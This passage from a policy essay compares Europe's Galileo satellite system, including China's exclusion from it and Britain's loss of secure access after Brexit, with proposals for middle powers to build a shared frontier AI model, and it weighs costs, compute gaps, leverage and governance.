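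China had begun building its own regional system, BeiDou, before its exclusion, and launched the first satellites in 2000. By 2007, Chinese officials had told their European counterparts that they would expand BeiDou into a global system, then known as Compass. They planned to use the same frequencies as the PRS. European officials now made the same complaint Washington had made in 2001. They told SpaceNews that if someone threatened a dam, they could not jam the Chinese signal without cutting off their own emergency teams.

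China refused to move to another frequency. A Professor Shen said in The Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (2009) that if the frequency had unique military advantages, "we are not going to trade". Europe could not easily move either, because doing so would almost certainly reopen the 2004 agreement, according to a US official. Asked later about the partnership, a representative of a Chinese satellite maker said "we were invited, and then we were uninvited", according to Inside GNSS's *Brussels View*. BeiDou has offered a worldwide service since 2020.

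Britain had helped to pay for Galileo as an EU member. In 2018 the EU said that Britain would lose access to the encrypted signals after Brexit, citing legal limits that Britain had helped to set on sharing sensitive security information with non-members. British companies also lost the right to bid for the secure parts of the programme. The government said it would demand repayment, and newspapers suggested a figure of £1 billion, according to AFP's *UK to demand EU repayment in Brexit satellite row* (2018). There is no sign that Britain recovered the money. It considered building its own system for an estimated £3–5 billion but dropped the plan in 2020.

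Britain could bear losing access to a Galileo signal fairly easily because its armed forces still had the American military signal. But Europe had built Galileo to avoid depending on an ally's goodwill, and within two years of the system's first service, Europe was withdrawing that signal from Britain, which was an ally.

### The Oxford blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "AI bridge powers" build frontier models in partnership. Bridge powers are countries with substantial research talent, data and compute, but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone. The lead drafter works at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, and the other contributors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The blueprint doesn't list members, but a similar proposal, the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability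 club*, names the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea.

Abecassis and colleagues think these countries face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can copy their data, raise prices or cut them off. If they avoid those systems, their economies and armed forces fall behind. The June 2026 cut-off later gave them an example of the danger of dependency.

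According to the data that Abecassis and colleagues use, in October 2025 the United States had computing power equivalent to 1,079,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), and China had the equivalent of 231,000. The other six G7 countries together had 79,000, about a fourteenth of the American total.

The case for pooling is that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so ten countries can share the cost of one training run. Running the model costs more with every user, but each country can pay for its own use. The partners would also share specialised data and try to attract researchers home. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that figure includes people like a French researcher settled in California, so it measures how many have ties to these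 countries, not how many would move.

The blueprint has no total budget, only projections of what the leading developers will pay:

| Projected cost, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

These are costs for one run and one cluster, and a leading company may undertake several such projects a year. Abecassis and colleagues warn that the method is unreliable, and they cite much higher forecasts, including one of $10–100 billion for a single training run by 2030.

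The blueprint suggests appointed leaders who could act quickly under the members' oversight. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive access in proportion to their contributions, roughly as at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. The project would have a few main facilities, fewer than the number of members. The founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish them. The blueprint includes no voting rule and no terms for a member that leaves.

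Its central claim is that such a partnership "can feasibly produce frontier AI models", though Abecassis and colleagues also say that matching American or Chinese investment is not feasible in the short term. Their plan relies instead on new methods and a narrower focus. They cite DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which spent less and got results they describe as "below but comparable to" the frontier.

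### The blueprint against the figures for 2026

Spending has risen quickly since then. Abecassis and colleagues expected American companies to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. For 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. That is roughly thirty times the €20 billion or so of EU commitments that the blueprint counts on. The comparison exaggerates the gap in training spending, since much of the American money pays for serving customers. Even so, to keep up, the partnership would probably need far more money than its members have offered.

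The lag in model quality is harder to measure. The blueprint says the best open models are three months behind in some capabilities, but its table of options puts the lag at more than six months. In September 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index of several tests run by Artificial Analysis. Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its new open model, ahead of two other Chinese models, SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. This gap of about 12 points is hard to convert into months. But all three open models were Chinese, so countries that want a system from neither superpower would start further behind than this gap.

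The partnership would also depend on American hardware. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that, in practice, sufficient computing power means US-produced chips. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 advanced chips each, but the United States could delay or restrict the shipments. The partners would have some leverage in return if they included the Netherlands, which makes the machines that chipmakers need.

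*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) was written just after the June cut-off. Leicht doubts that clever alternatives can replace scale. He argues that if frontier AI is decisive and the United States stays unreliable, a country that wants real independence must compete using methods known to work, and he calls anything else "sovereignty theatre". He still prefers secure access deals and mutual dependence where they are possible, and thinks middle powers are badly organised for anything more ambitious.

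Leicht seems right about the blueprint's main gamble. If the partnership found a much cheaper way to train models, its richer competitors could copy the method and use it with more chips. Secrecy might delay them, but secrets could leak from a multinational project, as they did from Urenco.

### What governments have done

No government appears to have committed money to a joint frontier model of this kind. The nearest steps concern testing. In April 2026 the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). In September, 22 leaders, including those of Australia, Canada and Germany, called for mandatory safety tests and asked UN members to consider a new institution. They did not propose a shared system, and Hindustan Times' *World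 leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) does not list Britain or France among the signatories.

Countries are also buying more compute on their own. Britain drew pledges of over £4 billion in one week of June, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*, but much of that came from foreign companies such as the American chip designer AMD. A month later, a House of Commons committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies", as quoted in the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*.

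Many of the likely partners have moved closer to Washington. When the EU joined Pax Silica in June, the group also included Britain, India, Japan and South Korea, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). This need not rule out a second system, since a country can join a supply-chain group and still build models.

Some researchers recommend specialising instead. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) describes Vietnam's plan to raise its share of the world's outsourced chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1% to 8% in ten years. A country that supplies something the leader needs may get better treatment, as Intelsat's members did because the United States needed their ground stations. Specialising costs much less than building a frontier model, but the leverage lasts only until the leader finds another supplier.

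Chinese systems are the other obvious alternative. In Wang's *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety*, a Chinese academic calls European technological sovereignty a possible "illusion" and urges Beijing to make its products indispensable to middle powers. A country that adopted them would have a second supplier but still depend on a superpower.

### Whether a second system is worth the cost

Suppose ten countries would each lose 100 in a year without a good AI model. Whoever controls the only one could demand almost 100 from each of them for continued access. If the ten had a somewhat worse model of their own and would each lose only 30 by switching to it, the controller could demand only about 30 from each. The second system would then save them up to 700 in a year when the controller made such demands, even if they never switched. At a cost of 300 a year, it would be worth building if they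 otherwise expected these demands in more than about 43% of years.

If a free open model already limited each country's loss to 40, the second system would reduce the possible demands by only 100 in total and would not be worth 300, however ruthless the controller was. So the case for building it depends heavily on how far ahead the partnership's model would be of the best model anyone can download. Abecassis and colleagues expect governments to stop companies from publishing weights as models become more dangerous. That is plausible, but Chinese companies were still publishing strong models in September 2026.

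A third contender could also make the race more dangerous, as in the contest model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Abecassis and colleagues hope it would instead make the race safer, since a responsible project might attract the best researchers and push other developers to improve their standards. But if members had paid tens of billions to reach the frontier, they would probably press the project to hurry whenever it fell behind. A project that aimed only for a reliable model a year behind the leaders would add less pressure, though it would also protect its members less.

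The partners would then have to share control with one another. Germany and Italy argued over industrial leadership of Galileo for so long that they delayed the European Space Agency's €550 million contribution. An AI partnership would face the same argument over which members host the main facilities, and the hosts would gain the power to seize them. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it hard to agree on a blanket refusal of access. But this would do little to protect a single member that the others want to exclude, as Britain discovered. Giving any departing member the right to keep a copy of the current weights would be a useful safeguard. The others might refuse because a copy could leak or end up with an enemy, which is also why Europe kept outsiders away from the PRS.

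### Where the comparison with Galileo fails

Navigation systems coexist unusually well. A phone can use GPS and Galileo satellites together and often gets a better position than it would from either alone. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most devices kept working with GPS. Small differences in quality also rarely matter in navigation. A ship that knows its position to within five metres gains little from knowing it to within three, whereas a small advantage in AI might decide whether a cyberattack succeeds.

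Galileo's eight-year delay was also tolerable because GPS kept working in the meantime and the task of finding a position did not change. An AI partnership delayed that long would finish with a model several generations out of date and have to replace it almost at once.

The comparison is weakest if one project could gain a decisive lead. In the earlier worked example, B preferred war once it expected A's later chance of winning to exceed about 0.69. A second system close behind A's might keep that chance near 0.6, even without any promise from A. If progress is slow, a system a year behind might be enough. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, A could use that year to gain a lead that the second system could not close, and might hurry to do so because a rival was catching up.

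The United States might also be less tolerant of a rival AI system than it was of Galileo. It accepted Galileo on terms that let it jam the secure signal in a war. The closest equivalent for AI is US control over the chip supply, which Washington could use long before the partnership had a model to deploy.
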